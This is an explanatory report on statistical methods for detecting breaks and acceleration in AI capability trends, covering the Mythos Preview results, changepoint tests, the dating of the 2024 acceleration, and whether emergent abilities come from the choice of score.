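People who accepted the numbers explained them in four ways. The least interesting explanation is that the result was a fluke. It came from one model, and much of its excess over the trend could be due to a mix of benchmarks that happened to suit that model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers an outlier the most likely explanation, but adds that the result made very fast progress easier to imagine.

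Anthropic may also have been catching up. It had trailed its rivals on the public ECI, and a company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that already work elsewhere. Catching up would still leave a break in Anthropic's own series, but it would mean that the industry's frontier was moving no faster than before.

A larger model could also explain the excess. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as Anthropic's Opus models, and leaked information described a new tier above Opus. Suppose, for illustration, that its training compute was also five times that of its predecessor. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, that increase would be worth about half a year of frontier progress. The old trend already included a little of this growth, and the rest would be worth about five months, almost exactly Mythos Preview's excess.

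The match is partly luck, since the gain from extra compute is very uncertain and price is only a loose guide to training compute. But it means capability per training operation may not have changed. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that training took around 10^27 operations. Anthropic's December disclosure about training compute makes that figure look high but does not rule it out.

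The most consequential explanation is a real acceleration, in which AI systems help build their successors and each gain speeds up the next. In an informal Slack poll with 130 responses, Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as working without AI, though METR later suspected that the poll's figures were too high. Anthropic estimated that this gain would less than double overall progress, because experiments also need compute, and that doubling progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it measured. Greenblatt's estimate was much closer to a doubling, with a fourfold productivity gain speeding up overall progress by about 1.75 times.

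Anthropic's main argument against this explanation was that the rise up to Mythos Preview reflects work done with earlier, weaker models, so the help Mythos Preview gave researchers could only appear in its successors. Anthropic also interviewed the people responsible for the gains, who credited human research done without significant AI help. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly because the details are confidential. A research advance of this kind would still be a real break, probably a jump, whether the credit belongs to humans or AI.

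### How later models bore on the case

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was one point above the old trend line, within the error bars. Opus 4.8 followed in late May and, according to Anthropic, scored 155.5, against 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview on the same small set of tests. Neither result is strong evidence about acceleration, since Anthropic had probably finished most of the work on Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview could help. The slope ratio didn't change, because neither model set a record.

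*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by Mowshowitz, concludes from Opus 4.7's position that Mythos Preview exceeded the trend because it was larger. It also suggests that Anthropic probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than its other models. If so, Mythos Preview's true date was earlier than the one on the chart, and its excess was about one point larger for each extra month of delay.

Mythos 5 was a better test because it set a new record. It came out on 9 June, nine weeks after Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported a score of 161.29 for Mythos 5 and 158.91 for the best version of Mythos Preview. The table shows roughly what each account of Mythos Preview predicts for Mythos 5, taking the old rate as 13.6 points a year and the April excess as 5.8 points.

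| Account of Mythos Preview | Predicted score for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Outlier, old trend resumes | 155.5 |
| Jump, old rate resumes | 161.3 |
| Slope change to 28.8 a year | 163.9 |
| Slope change to 67.4 a year | 170.5 |

The actual score of 161.29 almost exactly matches the prediction for a jump. Its 95% interval, from 157.32 to 165.39, excludes the predictions for an outlier and for the steepest slope change, but not for a doubled rate. The data don't justify reading much into so close a match, because the April excess came from an earlier version of the index and the two Mythos models may have errors in common. Anthropic argued that compounding gains would have moved Mythos 5 further from the old trend, and that this had not happened. METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on the model and found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, although it could not put an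 upper limit on the model's abilities.

Three more months of data also fit a one-time jump better than a lasting faster rate. In September Anthropic reported a score of 161.98 for Mythos 5.1, with an interval from 158.20 to 169.00. It also lowered the score of Mythos 5 by 1.8 points to 159.46, because it refits the whole index whenever it adds models and tests. That revision is nearly as large as the gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, so only scores from the same refit are comparable. If the September refit lowered Mythos Preview by the same amount, a jump followed by a return to the old rate would put Mythos 5.1 at about 162.6, and a rate of 28.8 points a year would put it at about 168.7. The reported score is close to the first figure, and the second is barely inside the interval. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward".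 METR later made its own estimate of Anthropic's pace, using more of the company's models.

Later scores make the cause of the jump less clear. In the spring, the Opus models stayed on the old trend line while the Mythos models were above it, which fits the idea that Anthropic had simply built a bigger model. But Opus 5, released over the summer, scored 160.73 in the September refit, more than Mythos 5. Either Anthropic had carried the gains over to its smaller models, or Opus 5 was itself larger than the earlier Opus models. We can't tell which from the public scores without a figure for training compute.

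## Searching a series for the date of a break

Anthropic's slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 depending on which of three releases it used as the break. An analyst who doesn't know when a trend changed has to estimate the date from the same few results used to detect the change. Statisticians have several methods for this, which differ mainly in how much the analyst must assume beforehand.

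### A date fixed in advance

The Chow test applies when the analyst picks the date for reasons unrelated to the scores, such as a developer's announcement of a new training method. It compares one straight line through all n results with two separate lines, one before the date and one after. If S0 is the sum of squared misses around the single line and S1 is the sum around the two lines, the test statistic is

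F = ((S0 − S1) / 2) / (S1 / (n − 4))

The numerator of F is the improvement in fit divided by two, because two lines have two more coefficients than one. The denominator is the scatter that remains around the two lines. The test converts F to a p-value, the probability of an improvement at least this large if the trend never changed.

Splitting a series never makes the fit worse, because the two lines can both use the single line's slope and level, as *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) points out for climate data. The fewer the results, the more the fit has to improve to pass the test. At the 5% level, the two lines must remove 63% of the squared misses if there are ten results, 37% if there are seventeen and 21% if there are thirty. The test also needs at least three results on each side of the date, because a line passes exactly through any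 two points. It therefore can't detect a break that only the newest one or two models show, and the prediction interval is the better tool for that case.

### Searching every date

More often, an analyst notices a bend in a chart and then looks for its date. The Quandt–Andrews test runs a Chow test at every date with at least as many results on each side as the analyst requires, and takes the largest F statistic. It gives the most likely date of a break and a p-value for the null hypothesis of no break.

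The largest F needs a higher critical value than a single F, because testing many dates makes a large F more likely by chance. With seventeen results and at least three on each side of the break, there are twelve possible dates. If the twelve tests were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5% level 46% of the time in a series with no break. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true rate is lower, but still far above 5%. Statisticians have published higher critical values for this test, but they are approximations for long series. With ten to thirty results, it is safer to simulate thousands of series without a break, run the same search on each, and count how often the largest F exceeds the observed one.

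Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) took this approach in *TasteVal* to test whether AI models' skill at designing experiments had started to improve faster. Their benchmark has eight AI research tasks. The model under test proposes experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. The budget is 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same budget, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

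Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is the compute multiplier, the chip time the expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs to reach it. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. For models far from expert level, they compare each model with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result to the expert scale. The multiplier measures capability per unit of compute, but it counts only the chip time for experiments, not training compute or the tokens a model generates while thinking.

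The multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.30 for Claude Opus 5.5. In a search over seventeen frontier models, the F-statistic was largest, at 26.5, for a break on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Jaffe and Sherburn then resampled the residuals from a single trend to create 3,000 series without a break, and fewer than one in a thousand gave an F that large. Up to that date the multiplier had a doubling time of 14.0 months, which then shortened to 3.0 months.

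They ran the same search on a second measure, the performance multiplier, which compares the model's final score with the expert's regardless of how much compute each used. The largest F was again at 11 December 2025, but it was only 7.2, and 12% of the simulated series reached at least that value by chance. If they had fixed the date in advance, the same F with seventeen models would have had a p-value of about 0.8%, so the break would have looked highly significant. They kept a single trend for this measure, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

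Uncertainty about the date also makes the estimated rate less certain. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and searched for the date again each time, the break fell on 11 December in 48% of the samples and on the release of GPT-5.4 in another 20%. The 95% interval for the later doubling time was 1.7 to 5.0 months. Treating the date as known narrows the interval to 2.3–4.8 months, so uncertainty about the date accounts for about a quarter of its width. Most of the rest comes from the choice of tasks, because a model's multiplier can differ between tasks by orders of magnitude. The earlier doubling time is even less certain, with an interval of 6.6 to 54 months, because only six of the seventeen models came out before GPT-5.2.

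The break appeared in at least 91% of the resampled datasets for every variation of the method except the one that dropped the two newest models, where it appeared in 82%. It also appeared when Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the multiplier against the ECI instead of time. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 index points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points afterwards, so faster general progress does not explain the change.

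Only the compute multiplier broke, which is harder to explain. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about ninefold and the performance multiplier about threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose another eightfold, but the performance multiplier only 1.6-fold. One possible reason is that scores improve slowly late in a run, so a small gain in the final score can correspond to a large saving in compute. If so, steady progress in performance could look like a sharp acceleration in compute efficiency.

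### Segmented regression and the BIC

Segmented regression usually requires the two lines to meet at the break, which allows a slope change but no jump. The analyst tries many dates and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared misses, S. To decide whether the bent line is worth its extra parameters, many analysts use the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = n × ln(S / n) + k × ln(n)

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, including the break date, and we choose the model with the lower BIC. The first term gets smaller as the fit improves, and the second gets larger as k increases.

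Epoch AI applied this method to seventeen frontier scores on the ECI from December 2021 to December 2025, trying 5,000 dates. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The bent line had about two-fifths less squared error than a straight line, which lowered the BIC by 9.1, but its two extra parameters added 5.7. The net reduction of 3.4 corresponds to odds of nearly six to one for the bent line, if the two models were equally likely beforehand. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples.

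BIC is lenient in short series. With ten results, two extra parameters lower the BIC if they remove more than 37% of the squared error, while the Chow test, which also adds two, requires 63%. With thirty results the thresholds are almost the same, at 20% and 21%. For the performance multiplier in TasteVal, the F of 7.2 means that fitting two lines instead of one removed 53% of the squared error. That would lower the BIC by 12.7, and the three extra parameters would add only 8.5. BIC would therefore have favored a break, even though random series produced one as strong 12% of the time.

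Some analysts use the ratio of the slopes instead of the criterion. Ho and colleagues tested a rule on simulated benchmark data that raised an alarm whenever the later slope was at least twice the earlier one. With moderate noise, the rule detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But it also raised an alarm in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. At the average rate, if one period in five contained a real acceleration and the rule caught every one, only about 40% of its alarms would be real. On real data, the rule found a break in April 2024 with a ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold of two.

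A writer on LessWrong checked in another way whether a few points caused the bend in METR's time horizons. The writer deleted a random fifth of the frontier models, fitted a straight line and a bent line to the rest, compared their BICs, and repeated this a few thousand times, concluding that the bent line clearly fitted better. Half of the estimated break dates were between late February and early May 2024, but 5% were at the beginning of 2023 or earlier.

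A more flexible curve always fits at least as well, since the analyst can use the extra parameter to hit the last point exactly. BIC penalizes extra parameters, but the size of the penalty is arguably arbitrary. An alternative is to state the starting odds openly, for example four to one in favour of a straight line, and then update them on the data. With those odds, Epoch AI's result for the ECI would leave the bent line only slightly ahead, at about 1.4 to 1.

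### Several breaks

AI progress may have sped up more than once, in 2024 and again in late 2025. The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to any number of breaks. The analyst sets a minimum segment length and a maximum number of breaks, and the method finds the best-fitting dates for each number of breaks up to that maximum. The analyst then uses a series of F tests or the BIC to choose how many breaks to keep.

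Trying every combination of dates is slow in a long series. *Rethinking Nonstationarity in Time Series* (2025) describes a faster procedure called dynamic programming. The best way to divide a series into three segments is the best way to divide some earlier part into two, plus one line for the rest. The computer can therefore solve the short problems first and reuse the answers. The procedure originally allowed gaps between segments, and the paper adapts it to lines that must meet.

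With seventeen results and at least three in each segment, there are only 45 ways to place two breaks, so testing them all is fast. The difficulty is that two breaks require three lines and two dates, which means fitting eight parameters to seventeen results. The BIC favors a second break only if it removes at least 39% of the squared error that remains after the first. A real second break can go undetected in a series this short, so failing to find one is weak evidence that progress changed only once.

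### Updating after each release

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that processes a series one result at a time. After each result, it gives a probability for every possible run length, the number of results since the last changepoint. The analyst has to supply the chance that the trend changes between one result and the next, and a range of plausible values for a new trend.

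For each possible run of results since the last break, the algorithm calculates the probability of the new result using only the data in that run. It multiplies this by the run's previous probability and by the chance that the run continued, and assigns the remaining share to the possibility that a break follows. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The forecast for the next result is an average over all the run lengths, weighted by these probabilities, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one date for the break.

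Suppose the old trend predicts the next score with a standard error of two points, and the new model scores five points above the forecast. An ordinary test would give a p-value of about 1%. If the analyst expects the first score on a new trend to be spread around the old forecast with a standard deviation of ten points, the new score is four times as likely under a new trend as under the old one. Whether that is convincing depends on how often the analyst thinks trends change.

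| Assumed frequency of changes | Probability that the new score starts a new trend |
|---|---|
| Once in 50 results | 8% |
| Once in 20 results | 17% |
| Once in 5 results | 50% |

The 17% also falls to 7% if the analyst assumes a standard deviation of thirty points instead of ten, because a wider spread gives less probability to each particular score.

Adams and MacKay demonstrated the method on 4,050 measurements from a well, three years of daily stock returns and 111 years of mining accidents. In series that long, the data soon outweigh the starting assumptions. With only ten to thirty AI releases, they often don't, and there is no good base rate on which to base those assumptions, because AI Impacts' count of past breaks omits those worth less than ten years of progress. The method also assumes that the trend after a change is independent of the trend before it. If the series jumps and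 then resumes its old rate of growth, the method discards what the earlier data showed about the slope, so its forecasts stay uncertain until several more models are released.

### Predicting results the curve has not seen

The methods above mostly compare a straight line with a broken one, so they can find a break in a curve that accelerates smoothly. For example, fitting a separate straight line to each half of a noiseless quadratic curve leaves 94% less squared error than fitting one line to the whole curve, although the curve has no break. Epoch AI's estimate of a break in April 2024 has this weakness because Epoch did not test for smooth acceleration.

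In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a broader comparison on four measures of capability. These were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each:

- a straight line
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line with at most one break, chosen by BIC
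- five smooth curves, ranging from a slightly accelerating line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date

Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts, which answers the objection that flexible curves always fit better. For the ECI, it ran a walk-forward check, as in the six-record example, starting with the data up to June 2024. Before running the comparison, it chose the average error over the next six months as its main measure. It also prepared the data in four ways, and its conclusions held for all of them. One of the four drew straight lines between record scores so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

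Epoch AI then removed one result at a time to see whether the ranking of the curves changed. Any curve that beat the overall top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. With twenty results or fewer, one such trial is enough, so many curves can easily qualify. Epoch AI calls the procedure approximate, not a formal test.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best overall. The reasoning line began with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well on each individual measure, so the study gives strong evidence of acceleration but does not establish a precise rate. The two lines also did well partly because of hindsight, since a forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a line to.

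WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models released before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

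### Dating the 2024 acceleration

Estimates of when progress sped up differ by about six months.

| Series | Method | Date | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Two lines that meet | April 2024 | 8 to 15 points a year |
| ECI | Reasoning and non-reasoning models | September 2024 | 6 to 14 points a year |
| METR time horizon | Two lines that meet | October 2024 | 40% faster |

The Epoch AI study that found the April date gives a 90% interval from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. That interval ends more than three weeks before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Taken literally, it means progress sped up before those models came out.

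The difference may come from the method. If the frontier jumped in September 2024 and then rose faster, a model that requires the two trend lines to meet would date the break too early. With slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, a jump of about 3.5 points in September makes the lines cross in early April. That jump is smaller than o1's lead over the middle of the range that the older trend predicted, so the April date does not rule out reasoning models as the cause. It doesn't prove they were the cause either, because developers increased reinforcement learning and inference spending in the same few months, and a search for a break date cannot separate changes that happened together.

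METR's data are also ambiguous about the timing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and said that progress might have sped up in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 historically. On those figures, most of the acceleration came in 2025.

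The choice of tasks affects the size of the change. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the original 170 tasks with 228 and remeasured fourteen of the models.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, though the models had not changed. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Growth is faster in later years with either set of tasks, but the size of the acceleration depends on which set is used.

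Errors in the human completion times matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Individual time horizons could change by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all models equally moves the whole line up or down without bending it. A bias that grows with task difficulty could bend it, for example if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check for that.

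In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still defends a single exponential trend because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That comparison leaves out most of the models released after the suspected break. Newer models are hard to add because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

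Part of the bend could also come from the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In METR's original estimates, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about 30 minutes in October 2024. The frontier therefore crossed this easy range just before the estimated break, which probably exaggerated its progress in 2024. The easy range can't explain the rapid growth of 2025, when the longest horizons went from about one hour to about five.

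## Emergent abilities and the choice of score

Fithian's recalculation of time horizons suggests that a bend in a trend can come partly from how a test scores performance. AI researchers have argued since 2022 about a similar problem with emergent abilities, which seem absent in smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones. On a chart of capability against training compute, an emergent ability looks like a break because models go from guessing to competence with one more step in compute.

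### Abilities that appeared with scale

About 450 researchers compiled BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tasks. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that performance on most of the tasks rose smoothly with model size, but on others it stayed near zero and then jumped. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) grouped these jumps with similar results in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They plotted most of the results against training compute.

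| Ability | Model | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| MMLU, exam questions on 57 subjects | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher (DeepMind) | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Each figure is the training compute of the first model that did clearly better than chance. On MMLU, where each question has four options, models trained with around 10^22 operations scored no better than chance.

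The Word in Context benchmark shows how an emergent ability can mislead a forecaster. GPT-3 failed it even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but was trained with about eight times the compute, later passed. A forecast that extended the flat trend in earlier scores would have predicted another failure.

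The threshold for an ability varies between models. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 training operations for the arithmetic tasks, roughly five times as many as GPT-3. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a mid-sized PaLM did better than chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, which had more parameters and more training compute, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. Lowering a threshold in this way increases capability per training operation, unlike reaching it by using more compute.

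### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

Wei and colleagues already suspected that some of the jumps came from the scoring. Many tasks gave credit only for an exact match. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they also measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answer. The loss fell among the small models even while their accuracy stayed near chance.

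In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this suspicion into a general explanation. A language model writes an answer one token at a time. If it gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L. For an answer of 20 tokens, that gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
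|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

If token errors are independent, the share of 20-token answers that are fully correct is the token accuracy raised to the 20th power. Raising token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.81 then adds a third of a percentage point to that share, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 15 points. Longer answers make the curve sharper. Errors in real answers are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula reproduces the general shape of the published jumps.

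This effect can push a score outside the prediction interval even when there is no real discontinuity. In the invented series below, each model makes 30% fewer token errors than the one before, so the underlying rate of improvement is constant.

| Release | Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 12.0 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 58% | 8.4 | 0.0% |
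| 3 | 71% | 5.9 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 79% | 4.1 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 86% | 2.9 | 4.5% |
| 6 | 90% | 2.0 | 11.9% |
| 7 | 93% | 1.4 | 23.1% |

A straight line fitted to the first six models' shares of fully correct answers predicts 10% for the seventh model, with a 95% interval that ends at 21%. The actual share is 23%, so the test detects a break. If the analyst instead fits the line to the logarithm of the token error rate, the seventh model is exactly on trend.

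A smooth score must also be put on a scale where steady progress is a straight line, which here is the logarithm of the error rate. A straight line through the number of wrong tokens predicts −0.9 for the seventh model, so the real figure of 1.4 would look like a slowdown, though not a statistically significant one.

### Making jumps appear and disappear

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring. When they counted an answer as right only if every digit matched, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model. When they counted how many tokens they had to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with model size.

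They then kept the strict scoring and generated more test questions. Every model scored above chance, including the small ones that had seemed unable to do the task. A short test can't reliably measure a very low success rate. A model that gets about 1% of answers right, like the one with a token accuracy of 0.80, has about a 31% chance of scoring exactly zero on a test of 100 questions.

Too few model sizes can also create a false jump. OpenAI offered four sizes of GPT-3 for these experiments, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next. A gradual improvement between those two sizes would look like a jump.

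The second test covered all of BIG-Bench. Its creators had devised an emergence score, which divides the total rise in performance by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes. Performance of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 gives an emergence score of 4, while 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40 gives 40. By this measure, emergence appeared under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 scoring rules. In a list compiled by hand by Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, it appeared under only 4, and two of those accounted for more than 92% of the emergent results. One was exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right. The other was multiple-choice grade, which gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

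That share is limited evidence that the scoring causes the jumps. If most BIG-Bench tasks use one of those two rules, most emergent results would too, even if the scoring had no effect. Rescoring the same outputs is a better test. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with LaMDA, whose outputs were public, on tasks where its multiple-choice grade jumped. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the probabilities a model assigns and the correct answer.

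Finally, the researchers created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. The average error of autoencoders, which compress images and then reconstruct them, fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Image classifiers showed the same pattern when they were scored as correct only if they got a whole set of images right.

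Searching widely for jumps also turns up some by chance, as does searching for the date of a break. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about ten families of models, or roughly 88,000 combinations. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some of the reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models never have them.

### Jumps that survive a smooth score

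Replying in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under another score but argues that users often care about exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to show whether the model can add.

Wei also argues that a smooth score is valuable mainly if it can predict the strict one, and knew of no substantial evidence at the time that it could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper does not explain how to predict which scores will improve abruptly, or when. In the invented series, an analyst can calculate the share of fully correct answers from the token accuracy, but only by knowing the length of the answers and assuming that errors are independent. For real tasks,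 analysts seldom know the answer length or whether errors are independent.

Some jumps also remained under smooth scores. In Wei's data, the cross-entropy loss on transliterating from the phonetic alphabet still had a large kink. In response to the objection that researchers tested too few model sizes, Wei accepts that improvement might look continuous if they could test every size in between. But the small models' results would still form a flat line, and extending that line would not predict the rise.

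Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most detailed reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Performance improved from the start on eight sets, but on the other four it stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Two of those four were multiple-choice exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the turning point on both remained when they measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy.

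Du and colleagues also argue that the Brier score can show smooth progress when there is none. Suppose one model gives option A a probability of 100% on every four-option question, and another gives each option 25%. Neither has learned anything about the questions. If each option is correct equally often, the first model has an average Brier score of 1.5 and the second 0.75, where lower is better. A series of models that moves from the first pattern to the second appears to improve steadily, but only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing. On the four tasks where LaMDA's jumps had disappeared, they found that only the largest model did better than guessing. Their calculation assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the scores by the number of options.

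The probability of the correct option can mislead in a similar way if analysts look at it alone. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that a multiple-choice result also depends on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose three models of increasing size give the correct option probabilities of 20%, 30% and 38%, and the most likely wrong option 25%, 40% and 35%. The probability of the correct option rises steadily, but only the third model answers correctly. An analyst would also need a trend for the wrong options to forecast that change.

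By November 2026 the dispute had mostly narrowed to how many of the jumps the choice of score explains. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, conclude that it explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and inside models during training. For example, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next improves abruptly during training, even though researchers measure it with a smooth score, the difference between the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Barez and colleagues say it remains unclear which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms.

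### Many small jumps and a smooth loss

If abilities can really appear suddenly, it is puzzling that the overall loss falls so smoothly as models grow. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain this by supposing that a smooth loss is the sum of many small jumps. Their model makes three assumptions:

- Knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, which a network either has or lacks.
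- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
- The frequency with which text calls for each quantum follows a power law, so a few are needed constantly and most are needed rarely.

The k-th most common quantum is needed for a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss from b to a wherever it is needed. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of a, plus (b − a) times the share of text that needs the remaining quanta. Summing the shares for those quanta gives a total proportional to n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's size, so the loss above a falls as a power of size, as it does in real models.

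Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to say whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. They chose the subtask frequencies to make α 0.4, so the most common subtask made up about a third of the examples and the hundredth most common about one in 1,800. Networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, at different sizes and after different amounts of training, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. A network that learned the hundredth subtask went from guessing to nearly perfect on it, but this affected only 0.05% of the examples.

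Real language models fit this picture less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, an open family of different sizes, on about ten million tokens. For some tokens the loss fell at one model size, but for most it fell at several, as if the prediction depended on several quanta. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model accurately predicts how the loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with the number of training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites newer work in which researchers split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average conceals.

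In this account, an ability can appear suddenly without any break in capability per training operation. A network can do a task that needs several quanta only once it has learned the rarest of them. Its score on a benchmark for that task may then jump while the overall loss stays on its old trend. An index that combines many benchmarks averages over such jumps in the same way, so a jump in the index needs a different explanation from a jump on a single test.

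### Predicting the jump

Predictions of emergence have improved since Wei's reply. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether small models that still perform at chance can help predict when larger ones will succeed. They took versions of an open model saved at different points in its training and finetuned each one, training it further on examples of the task. The finetuned versions began to beat chance at an earlier point in the original training than the versions that weren't finetuned, and finetuning on more examples moved that point earlier.

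The researchers measured the threshold E by pretraining loss, and found that it follows a formula:

E = k × log(D)^α + C

Here D is the number of finetuning examples, and k, α and C are constants to fit. Snell and colleagues estimated the constants from small models, then reduced D to the few examples that a user might put in a prompt to forecast when a model will succeed without any finetuning. On all four benchmarks tested, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true threshold, in units of loss. In some cases they could predict success in models with up to four times as much training compute. If compute per training run grows 4.5-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues' figures imply, that is about eleven months' warning. The method answers part of Wei's objection, but it requires a model's saved versions, its pretraining loss and the ability to finetune it, which outsiders seldom have for a frontier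 model. Snell and colleagues also found that jumps on MMLU and the CommonsenseQA benchmark persisted under a probability-based score.

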